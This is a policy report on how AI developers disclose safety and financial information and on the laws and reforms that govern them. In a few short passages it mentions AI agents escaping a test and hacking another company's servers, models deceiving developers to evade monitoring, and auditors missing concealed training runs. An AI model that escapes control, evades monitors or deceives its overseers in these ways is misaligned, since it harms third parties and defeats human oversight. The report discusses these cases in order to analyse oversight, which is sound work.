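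The effect of regulation is harder to assess. Developers that had signed at least part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored 11 points higher than the others. Wan and colleagues doubt that the code caused this, because the code appeared midway through their work. Companies that already published more may have been more willing to sign. Later editions could show a larger effect as new legal duties to publish come into force.

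Competition gives listed and private developers the same reason for secrecy. Anthropic, then private, replied to 27 of the 100 questions that the information was proprietary. Google withheld information on 30, in some cases citing trade secrets or security, and Amazon withheld information on 33.

Company leaders also have a lot of choice over how much they disclose. Among the six developers that appear in every edition, Meta fell from the highest score in 2023 to the lowest in 2025, although it was listed the whole time. AI21 Labs rose from 25 to 66 while it stayed private. The new questions account for some of these changes, but ownership can't account for any. Stanford HAI concludes that a developer's score depends mainly on how much priority it gives to transparency. That is plausible, but the index doesn't directly measure what leaders want, and a change of leadership often coincides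 with a change in products or competition.

### Disclosure and conduct

These scorecards mostly measure what companies publish, so a high score does not mean a developer acts safely. A company could describe its weak safety tests in detail and outscore a more careful one that published nothing. In the White House study, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting their models from theft, but some may have good security that they prefer not to describe. In some cases, the transparency index also gives developers points for saying that they lack a piece of information and naming the company that has it.

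A transparency score can fall while a regulator learns more about the developer. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that developers increasingly share information privately, and that recent laws and voluntary commitments encourage this. Outsiders can't use information shared this way, and an index based on public documents can't count it.

The scorecards also largely leave out company finances, where a stock market listing makes the clearest difference. The transparency index does include the cost of building a developer's main model, but only IBM ($10 million) and Writer ($7–8 million) gave a figure. Google, Amazon and Meta did not, although they publish audited accounts every year.

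Research on pollution is a better test of conduct because it covers many more companies and measures what they do. Shive and Forster found that independent private companies are less likely to pollute than similar listed ones, which contradicts the idea that public shareholders make companies behave better. One possible reason is that a family whose wealth and name are tied to one business worries more about fines and local anger than a manager who has to meet quarterly targets.

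Leading private AI developers, however, are not much like family businesses. OpenAI depends on large outside investors who expect a return, and in this way it is closer to the companies owned by private equity firms, which did no better than listed ones. Shive and Forster also found that, among listed companies, those with larger boards and more mutual fund owners had lower emissions. This suggests that how a company is supervised may matter more than whether it is listed.

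A legal duty to report may also change conduct. Saeri and colleagues cite a study of British listed companies that had to start publishing their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. The companies cut those emissions by about 8% compared with similar companies elsewhere in Europe. All the companies that had to report were already listed, so the new duty is a likelier cause than a change of ownership.

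## Disclosure laws that apply to AI developers whatever their ownership

California and the European Union already require AI developers to publish some safety information, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. All three base these duties mainly on how much computing goes into a model, so a private developer has almost the same duties as a listed one.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as any developer that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That total includes later fine-tuning, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Most of the law's duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Its whistleblower rules protect some safety staff.

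The $500 million threshold includes the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share its controlling owner. An AI subsidiary that earned $50 million would still count as large if its parent earned $5 billion. Google DeepMind and xAI therefore can't avoid the duties by keeping their own revenue low. An investor that doesn't control the developer, such as Amazon with Anthropic, is not an affiliate.

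The revenue test leaves a gap for start-ups. A private company could raise $10 billion, train a model above the computing threshold and sell nothing. It would have to report critical safety incidents, but it would not have to publish a safety framework or report on how it uses the model internally, and the law's fines would not apply to it. Outsiders may also be unable to tell which developers the law covers, because a private company does not have to publish its revenue or how much computing power it uses.

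A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, uses outside evaluators, protects model weights and manages its internal use of models. It must follow this framework, review it every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

When a frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and state how involved outside evaluators were. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for testing does not count as a release.

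Other information goes only to the state. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a confidential portal for incident reports and risk summaries. The public cannot obtain either through California's public records law.

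Only the attorney general can sue a large developer for breaking these rules. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is about what OpenAI earned every 40 minutes in 2025.

### New York's RAISE Act and its ownership statement

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. The amended act uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law and much of the same wording.

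New York's law is stricter than California's in the main ways the two differ. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million each. Frameworks must describe a developer's practices "in detail", a phrase California's law lacks. Large developers also fund the state office that receives their reports, and that office can consider requiring them to publish more.

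The act requires a large developer to file a statement of ownership with the office, which is part of the New York State Department of Financial Services, before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if its contents change materially.

New York's rule on ownership statements is one of the few in these laws that depend on a developer's ownership. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, if the developer or its ultimate parent is private, the statement must name everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of the developer or did in the previous five years. If the developer or its parent is listed, the statement must name only owners of 50% or more. The lighter rule for listed companies makes some sense, because US securities law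 already requires most shareholders with more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to report their holdings publicly.

At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation, an investor could hold a stake worth $42 billion and stay below the 5% threshold. The statement also covers ownership, so it may not show who controls a company. Anthropic's founders' company has 50.1% of the votes on most matters but no financial stake, and the act does not specify whether that counts as a 50% "interest".

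The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, but the act leaves open whether the public can see who owns them. The act exempts incident and internal-use reports from New York's public records law, but the exemption does not mention ownership statements. A journalist could therefore request one, although the state might refuse on other grounds, such as commercial confidentiality. A developer that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day.

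### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, if a developer offers them in the EU, wherever the developer has its headquarters. Its duties for these models began in August 2025. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. This presumption does not depend on revenue, so the strictest duties can apply to a start-up with no sales.

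A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign and has to show in other ways that it complies. Most of the detailed safety information goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

| Information | Who receives it |
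|---|---|
| Summary of the content used for training | Everyone |
| List of models with systemic risk, which the Commission must publish | Everyone |
| Summaries of safety frameworks and model reports | Everyone, but under the Code only where publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Description of the model's abilities and limits | Companies that build products on the model |
| Technical documentation, including computing and energy use | The AI Office, on request |
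| Full safety frameworks, model reports and serious incident reports | The AI Office |

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue would be about $393 million. No fine appears to have become public by early December, but four months is a short time for such a case. For models that were on the EU market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

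### A model used in secret for seven months

Suppose a private developer earned $2 billion in 2026. In January 2027 it finishes training a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and from February its staff use the model to write code and help train a successor. In May the model's agents escape from a test and break into another company's servers, causing $30 million of damage but no injuries. The developer releases the model in the United States and the EU in September.

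| When | California and New York | EU | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| By January | The developer publishes a safety framework and files its ownership statement in New York | It notifies the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass 10²⁵ operations | The framework; possibly the owners' names; later, the model's place on the Commission's list |
| February to August | It sends each state a summary of any internal-use risk assessment every three months | It follows its safety framework if it has signed the Code | Nothing about these assessments |
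| May | It probably has no duty to report the break-in | The Code probably requires a report to the AI Office within five days | Nothing, unless someone discloses it |
| September | It publishes a transparency report with summaries of its risk assessments | It sends the AI Office a model report and publishes a training summary | The transparency report and training summary |

The developer would probably not have to report the break-in to New York or California because both states define a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers deaths or injuries after a model escapes control or someone steals its weights, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The break-in injured nobody, and $30 million of damage is far below the $1 billion threshold for such a risk. An incident can also qualify without harm if the model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially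 increases catastrophic risk. If the agents had done that, the developer would have had 72 hours to tell New York and 15 days to tell California.

European law is less clear about the months before a model's release. The AI Act's introductory text generally excludes models that a company uses only for internal processes, but adds that models with systemic risk should always meet the relevant duties. A developer could argue that the act does not cover a model it has not yet offered to anyone.

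If the developer were listed, its safety duties would be the same. It might also have to tell investors about the break-in, but $30 million may be too little to be material for a company of its size.

### The case for keeping details private

Both state laws let developers remove information from the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Neither law requires routine checks of these redactions.

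Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, examine the risks of disclosing information about models that developers use in their own research and operations. If a developer revealed how much of its computing power it uses for internal work, rivals could infer its research strategy and might speed up their own research. Publishing how it monitors a model could help attackers, or the model itself, evade the monitoring. Describing the tasks it gives the model could reveal valuable working methods.

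They think developers can manage most of these risks by publishing general summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. For example, a developer could tell the public that its model generates training data and tell only a regulator where that data enters the training process. The developer could also publish some details after a short delay.

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers describe each model's abilities, uses, safeguards and internal rules. The quarterly summaries would be much more useful if they answered some of their questions, such as how long the model works without human direction and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code specifies what a developer must disclose about internal use. The Code does require a model report to describe how the developer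 has used the model, including to build other models, but the developer sends that report to the AI Office.

Outside scrutiny can also improve a company's defences. David Rein of METR spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

Companies have a weaker case for redaction when they fear only embarrassment. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a company might attract criticism if it revealed that its models work with little supervision, and that summaries can't remove this risk. Neither state law lists reputational damage as a reason for redaction.

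### The first year of SB 53

In December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to publish a plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan covered cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control over models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also published or updated fuller frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the five companies' documents sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules on who makes decisions.

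TensorFeed, a technology site, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each have a safety document written for the new laws alongside an older voluntary policy. SB 53 lets the attorney general fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, which probably means the document it published to comply with the law. A company could keep its stricter promises in the voluntary policy, where breaking them carries less legal risk. It still could not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk in either document.

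The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged in September that OpenAI had released its latest models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the allegation as a possible breach of SB 53. Outsiders can make this kind of complaint only because the framework is public.

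Nobody outside the state government can tell how many confidential reports California received in 2026 or judge their quality. From January 2027, the state's emergency office must produce a yearly report that combines the details of critical safety incidents and leaves out company names. New York's first report is due in 2028. If only one or two incidents occur in a year, an anonymous summary may contain little, because more detail could identify the company.

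OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July showed how narrow the incident rules are. SB 53 did not cover the attack, and Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this omission a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had originally opposed the law, but in August it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September the company disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models (CBS News, *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*). The public would not have learned of these cases from confidential state reports.

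California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days and that OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs of their escape. It also accuses the company of misleading the public about how closely it controlled such tests. Its cover cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, not SB 53, although an unfair competition case can rest on breaches of other laws. A developer can therefore face legal action over an incident that SB 53 did not require it to report. But the attorney general had to learn of the attack before suing, and Hugging Face had discovered it before OpenAI did.

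New York is still building its capacity to enforce the RAISE Act. Its oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*) and opened registration on 10 November. A week later, the attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit, which was still hiring staff (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). The registration portal is behind a login, and the state's announcement named no companies (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*).

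### Federal attempts to override state laws

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order can't repeal SB 53 or the RAISE Act. To override them, Congress has to pass a law that conflicts with or replaces them, or an agency has to persuade a court that existing federal law already does.

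Neither seems to have happened by early December 2026. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank report covering events up to June, the US government has stated that it wants a national law that would override state laws. States have meanwhile continued to act. Illinois has a law, SB 315, that takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

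Supporters of a single federal law argue that complying with differing state rules is expensive. The concern is reasonable if many states adopt different definitions, but California's and New York's laws are so similar that one framework could probably satisfy both. A federal law could improve on them by covering break-ins like the one at Hugging Face. If Congress overrode the state laws without creating equivalent duties, outsiders would lose the right to see the frameworks and transparency reports.

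California and New York can both accept a future federal rule on incident reports if it is at least roughly as strict as their own. California would then let developers report only to the federal government, while New York would still require a copy of each report at the same time.

### What developers can still choose

These laws mostly require what companies were already doing. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while more modest ones that matched existing practice became law. The laws still matter because a large developer can no longer stop publishing a framework when it becomes inconvenient.

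Developers write most of the content of their frameworks. SB 53 requires a company to explain how it sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, but doesn't specify the thresholds. Suppose one company promises to delay any model that gives useful help with a biological weapon, and another promises only to "consider appropriate measures". The attorney general could more easily prove that the first company had broken its promise, so the law may encourage vague wording. New York's requirement for detail might reduce this problem if the state enforces it.

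The laws also leave out most of a company's finances, even though a company short of cash may compromise safety by cutting testing or rushing a release. The quarterly summaries would not have to mention its debts. New York's ownership statement also would not show who could dismiss the chief executive.

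## Proposals for more disclosure and outside control

Even after California's and New York's laws, a private developer can keep its financial accounts secret, and outsiders have almost no say in what it builds. Some reformers would extend the rules for listed companies to large private ones. Others care less about accounts and want to place auditors inside the developers or give public representatives power over them.

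### Making large private companies report

The smallest change would be to count a company's real owners instead of the names on its share register. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, recommends that the SEC redefine "holder of record" this way. *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2025) also proposes counting the investors behind each special-purpose vehicle and excluding fewer employee shareholders from the count.

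Individuals put more than $3 billion into OpenAI's 2026 fundraising through banks. If they invested less than $1.5 million each on average, there are more than 2,000 of them, which would put OpenAI over the limit under a new count if they all hold the same class of shares. The main difficulty with such a count is that a company may not know who its indirect owners are. Anthropic banned investment vehicles from buying its shares and still could not keep track of them, so under the new count, investors it did not know about could have pushed it over the limit.

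Strauss and O'Reilly would also cap how much a company can raise under Regulation D before it has to report. But Regulation D is only the safer way to qualify for an exemption from registration. A developer that sells shares to three giant companies could instead rely on the general exemption for non-public sales, so a cap would have to cover sales made either way.

Senator Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, proposed requiring large private companies to register with the SEC regardless of how many owners they had. His Private Markets Transparency and Accountability Act of 2022 would have applied to companies whose shares were worth more than $700 million, excluding shares held by affiliates such as a controlling owner, and to companies with 5,000 employees and $5 billion of revenue. In his speech in the Congressional Record (2022), Reed argued that ordinary Americans already own such companies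 through pension plans and mutual funds. The bill's supporters included the AFL-CIO union federation, the association of state securities regulators and the Harvard law professor John Coates.

A test based on value would reach start-ups that California's revenue test misses. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines at billions of dollars in 2025, when neither had much to sell. But Reed's timetable was slow. Simpson Thacher's *Senate Bill Seeks Expanded SEC Registration of Private Companies* (2022) explains that a company would have had 18 months from the end of the financial year in which it first passed a threshold. xAI raised $6 billion in May 2024, so it would probably have had until the end of June 2026, and SpaceX had published the AI business's results by then.

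The bill was also very broad. Reed counted about 473 American start-ups worth at least $1 billion, and MFDF's *Senators Introduce Legislation Requiring Large Private Entities to Register with the SEC* (2022) notes that the fund managers Fidelity and Vanguard would probably have had to register too. A threshold of $100 billion would exempt most of these companies and still cover OpenAI. The Senate banking committee held hearings in December 2022, but the bill died without a vote, according to LegiScan's *Private Markets Transparency and Accountability Act* (2022).

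Moini would limit the duty to developers of the most capable models. They would file the same annual and quarterly reports as listed companies without having to list their shares. She cites an OpenAI outage in June 2025 that lasted about 12 hours and broke the customer service tools of businesses that relied on its models. Those businesses had no audited accounts from which to judge OpenAI's finances. Moini thinks her plan needs no new statute, but this is doubtful. The SEC can change how companies count holders, but Congress set the limits in section 12(g), so a test based on revenue or valuation would probably need a new law.

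Ordinary financial reports would still contain little about AI failures, so Strauss and O'Reilly want the SEC to define which ones a company must report promptly. Their list includes major outages and significant changes to a model's safeguards. They base the proposal on a 2023 SEC rule that gives listed companies four business days to report a cyberattack once they decide it is material. In 2025 they thought company filings should cover commercial risks but not runaway AI, though Anthropic's registration statement has since covered both.

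The SEC, by contrast, has proposed requiring less disclosure. Besides half-yearly reports, it has proposed lighter requirements for newly listed companies and for those whose publicly held shares are worth less than $2 billion. It estimates that 81% of listed companies would qualify, according to WilmerHale (2026). Anthropic and SpaceX are far too large to qualify by size but might benefit for a time as newly listed companies. Law360's *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures* reports that companies would also have to disclose less about their senior managers' pay.

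The SEC wants to open private markets to more Americans, according to Law360's *SEC Proposes Expanding Private Market Access*. The House has passed the INVEST Act, which has a similar aim, by 302 votes to 123 and sent it to the Senate (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

Supporters hope that lighter rules will persuade more companies to list, which would give the public more information overall. But lighter rules may not be enough, because companies can now easily raise money privately. Private securities sales under Regulation D grew from $588 billion in 2009 to nearly $2.4 trillion in 2025. Altman also gave safety, not the cost of reporting, as his reason for postponing OpenAI's listing.

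### Disclosure for workers, customers and neighbours

Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, thinks investor reports are the wrong starting point for disclosure. In *Corporate Reporting*, Lipton (2022) notes that Americans expect customers, workers and regulators to punish companies that behave badly, but these groups often lack the information to do so. Investors have much more information, so they can press managers for profit while everyone else struggles to push back.

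She would require every large company, measured by assets, employees and revenue, to report on its finances, governance, environmental impact, treatment of workers, political activity and protection of customers. For an AI developer, this could include a data centre's water use and how the company protects users' privacy. The duty would apply to both OpenAI and Alphabet, and they would have to report such facts even if the facts did not affect the share price.

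Lipton's *Not Everything is About Investors* (2019) traces similar proposals to the early twentieth century and the 1970s. Both times, lawmakers settled for disclosure to investors, whom they expected to represent society.

Lipton's plan is modeled on EU rules that require large companies to report on social and environmental matters whether or not they are listed. The EU's experience also supports critics who worry about cost. In December 2025, after complaints from business, EU negotiators agreed to limit the rules to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. In the United States, companies could also argue that requiring such reports violates their right to free speech. A federal appeals court used that reasoning to strike down part of an SEC rule on minerals from war zones. A requirement to report facts and figures would be easier to defend than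 a requirement that companies describe their own conduct as harmful. Congress has not adopted Lipton's plan.

### Regulating the company as well as the model

California and New York decide which developers to cover partly by how much computing went into a model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes basing coverage on characteristics of the company instead. Its illustrative wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

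They argue that the amount of computing used to train a model is becoming a poor guide to its danger, because a small model can perform very well if it has more time to work on each question. Their example is OpenAI's o1-mini, which outperformed many larger models at coding but probably used too little computing in training to pass the usual threshold. Deciding what computing to count is also hard. If a training run fails halfway and restarts, for instance, a developer could count the repeated work once or twice.

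A developer can create risks that aren't tied to any single model, for example by failing to protect a new training method from spies or by quietly abolishing the committee that approves releases. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, regulators could require developers to report at fixed intervals on new abilities, tests and precautions, so a company could not avoid reporting by calling a new model an update. They also mention stronger duties, such as appointing a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board, but don't endorse a particular set.

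A developer could try to escape the rules by dividing its spending, for example by spending $1.2 billion through three subsidiaries at $400 million each. The law could treat companies under common control as one, as bank regulators already do. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more concerned that dangerous abilities will spread to smaller developers. A company that copies existing methods might spend far less than $1 billion, so some rules on models would still have to apply to it.

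The proposal also has a practical gap, because outsiders can't see what a private company spends on research. A regulator would need the power to demand audited figures, and could publish a list of the developers that exceed the threshold. California's and New York's laws already go partway towards this approach with their revenue test and their rules on company safety frameworks. A spending test would also cover developers with large budgets and few sales.

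### Audits with inside access

A developer can publish a misleading safety report under any of these rules if nobody checks it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine confidential information and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. The auditors would study the whole company, including its internal models, security and decisions. Each audit would have one of four assurance levels, showing how much confidence readers should place in it.

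| Level | Time and access | What auditors could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system and some internal documents | Differences between written policy and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months; samples of training records, staff interviews, past incidents | Problems in areas they did not sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
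| 3: high | Several years; all models, and authority to examine any decision | Deception that also compromises the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections, checks on chips | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

If a developer secretly trained a model without safeguards, level 1 auditors would probably never find out, because they test the system the company gives them. Level 2 auditors might find traces if they happened to sample the right records. Level 3 auditors would compare the computing the company's chips could have done with the computing the company reported. If the records accounted for only 80% of what the chips could have done, the auditors could demand an explanation for the rest. Level 4 auditors would also check the chips and logs for tampering.

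Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all developers of the most capable models, and say the leading ones should reach level 2 soon. In January 2026 they did not think levels 3 and 4 were feasible yet, but estimated that methods might be ready in 2027 if investment began soon. Their cost estimates are very uncertain, but even $5 million a year would be less than 0.04% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. Finding enough qualified auditors would probably be a bigger problem than the cost.

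Who pays an auditor matters more than the amount. An auditor who depends on a developer's fees has a reason to avoid upsetting it, as Arthur Andersen did with Enron. At the lower levels, Brundage and colleagues would let the developer pay but require auditors to disclose financial ties, have other sources of income and wait before taking a job at a company they audited. From level 3, they would require the money to come from someone else. One option is a fund financed by a compulsory levy. If ten developers each paid in $1 million and a regulator assigned the auditors, no developer could threaten to hire a friendlier firm. New York already charges large developers for the office that oversees them.

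Illinois has gone furthest towards compulsory audits. Its law, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor must have access to all the material it needs but must follow the developer's confidentiality rules (DLA Piper, 2026). The auditor checks whether a developer has met its own standards (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026), so a developer that sets low standards can pass easily.

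Other governments are considering similar rules. In September, California created a framework for independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). A new bill there, the Assure Act, would place outside auditors in major AI companies (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026). In Congress, two legislators from different parties have circulated a draft bill that would require the federal government to license the auditors.

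The auditors also need supervision. Brundage and colleagues suggest a nonprofit like the one that oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States, with power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The executive branch is considering a broader self-regulatory organisation for AI, according to Lawfare. All leading developers would have to obey its rules, much as brokers have to obey FINRA's, and could appeal to a government agency and then the courts. Critics fear that developers would control such a body, or that it would stifle them. Developers are more likely to control it if a few companies provide most of its staff and money.

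### Changing who decides

Auditors can report a problem, but they can't normally stop a release. Changing who sits on the board could give outsiders more power. Employees elect half the supervisory board in German companies with more than 2,000 staff, although the chair, whom shareholders usually choose, can break a tie. Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act, which was first introduced in 2018 but has not become law, would let employees elect at least 40% of the directors of American companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, whether listed or private.

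*Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), a study by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining of German companies where employees held a third of the board seats, found no sign that employee directors discouraged investment, as critics worry they would. At AI developers, though, directors elected by staff who own valuable shares might be no more cautious than other directors, as the staff revolt at OpenAI in 2023 suggests. Employee directors could at least make sure the board heard about a faulty safety test, but their duty of confidentiality would usually stop them from telling the public.

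A government could appoint public-interest directors instead. The US president used to choose three of the 15 directors of Comsat, a private satellite company that Congress created in 1962. But a few outside directors can achieve little if managers control the information they receive. Government directors sat on the board of the Union Pacific railway in the 1860s while insiders overcharged the railway through a construction company they owned.

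Trustees also need information, and some need more power. Anthropic's trustees can replace directors but can't delay a release, whereas a committee of the OpenAI Foundation can stop one. Anthropic could give its trustees the same right and their own technical staff, and remove the founders' power to overrule them with employees' support. But existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, so a stronger trust might still not answer to anyone outside it. If the trust published its reasons for each delay, or for allowing a release despite a warning, its decisions would be easier to judge.

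The US government already exercises some control over releases. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, reported in August that the Trump administration was regularly blocking the release of leading models using criteria it had not specified. Without knowing the criteria, the public can't tell whether officials are being careful, acting arbitrarily or pursuing a political aim.

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, ask companies for a smaller first step. They want every developer to answer three questions in public:

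1. Which person inside the company can stop a model, and who is responsible if it goes ahead?
2. Which outsiders review that decision, and what power do they have if they object?
3. What will the company do if AI systems develop new ones too quickly for people to review?

An answer must name a person, give the date the arrangement began and include a number others can verify. It must also describe a stop someone has used or tested, or state that no one has done so. By this standard, Kolter's testimony about the two delays at OpenAI was only a partial answer, because the public still doesn't know the dates or who made the final decision.

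To answer the third question, a developer would publish how long it takes to build a model and how long to check one. Suppose it finishes a new version every 20 days but checks versions one at a time, taking 35 days for each. After 200 days it would have built ten versions and checked only five.

Publication costs little and reveals no technical secrets, so one developer could begin without waiting for the others. Contracts that let outsiders stop a model would come later, followed eventually by laws. Naming one person could make that person a scapegoat, or lead managers to refuse every risk to protect their record. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want reviews to judge whether the person considered the evidence and answered warnings, not just how the decision turned out. They also accept that a record does not create accountability unless it can have consequences. The plan is voluntary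 for now, and companies with poor answers have the least reason to take part.

### Public ownership

A government that owns shares gets some of the rights of private investors. State-backed funds from Abu Dhabi and Qatar have already invested in OpenAI and Anthropic respectively, and France's public investment bank has invested in Mistral. The United States bought about 10% of the chip maker Intel in August 2025, with support from President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders, but it took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. A stake like that gives the public a share of the profits but little control, and does not give citizens access to the company's records.

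A golden share lets a government veto a few company decisions without making a large investment. The United States received one in US Steel in 2025 and can use it to block certain plant closures and a move of the headquarters. A government with a golden share in an AI developer could block a foreign takeover or a plan to weaken the safety trustees. European governments have less freedom to use golden shares because the EU's highest court has struck down several for deterring investors from other countries.

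Governments could also run their own AI developers. Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal of Vanderbilt University argued for public AI in 2024, partly because they thought governments should not depend on a few companies. In 2025, two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released a model called Apertus, along with its training data and methods. It is much more open than commercial models but much smaller. A rough calculation from its size and training data suggests that training took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixteenth of California's threshold. Matching the leading developers would cost a government many billions of dollars, and public ownership would not guarantee openness if the military were the main customer.

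Owning shares in a developer also gives a government a reason to regulate it gently. A 10% stake in OpenAI would be worth $85 billion at the company's March 2026 valuation. If a regulator delayed a model and the company's value fell by 5% as a result, the government would lose about $4.3 billion. Officials might also treat the company's competitors more harshly. Putting the shares in an independent fund and keeping the regulator separate would reduce this conflict of interest. The US nuclear regulator already applies the same reporting rules to a federally owned plant as to private ones.

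Even a government with no financial interest in a developer may have goals other than safety. The Department of War has punished Anthropic for restricting military use of its models. If the government had held a share with veto rights, it could have threatened to block the company's other plans until Anthropic gave in. Such pressure may be a stronger objection to public control than the risk of lenient regulation. The case for public ownership of the leading American developers still rests mainly on examples from other industries.

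### Which remedy fits which gap

| Gap | Remedy | Main weakness | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles hide the number of investors | Count beneficial owners | Misses developers with a few large investors | Recommendation to the SEC |
| Large private developers publish no accounts | Reporting based on value, revenue or staff | May cover hundreds of unrelated companies | Reed's bill failed in 2022 |
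| Group accounts conceal an AI subsidiary's results | Separate figures for each developer, as for some foreign banks' US units | Parent companies can still shift costs between units | No US requirement |
| Investors' reports omit harm to others | Lipton's reports for the wider public | Cost and free speech challenges | Academic proposal |
| Rules on models miss company-wide risks | Duties based on research spending | Misses cheap but dangerous models | Partly reflected in state laws |
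| Outsiders can't check safety claims | Independent audits | Auditors may depend on the companies they check | Compulsory in Illinois from 2028 |
| Confidentiality stops staff from warning others | Wider whistleblower protection | Dangers may be hard to prove in advance | Bill in Congress |
| Nobody outside can stop a release | Stronger trustees, a regulator or a veto share | Whoever holds the power may misuse it | A few private arrangements; unexplained federal holds |

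### Would these reforms backfire?

Companies often warn that disclosure will help rivals and attackers. That is a good reason to keep model weights and detailed security plans confidential, but it hardly applies to a company's debts or the name of the person who approved a release. Audits create a different risk because each auditor could leak secrets or take them to a competitor. Developers can limit this risk by having auditors work on monitored computers on company premises. Software that lets both sides protect their secrets during a test is less mature, and Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried it only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

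Some developers might threaten to leave, but they would still be subject to rules that apply wherever they sell their models, unless they gave up those customers. Rules that depend on where a company is incorporated would be much easier to escape. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas without having to move its operations, so a state that required public-interest directors might lose companies to another state. Board reforms would therefore work better at the federal level.

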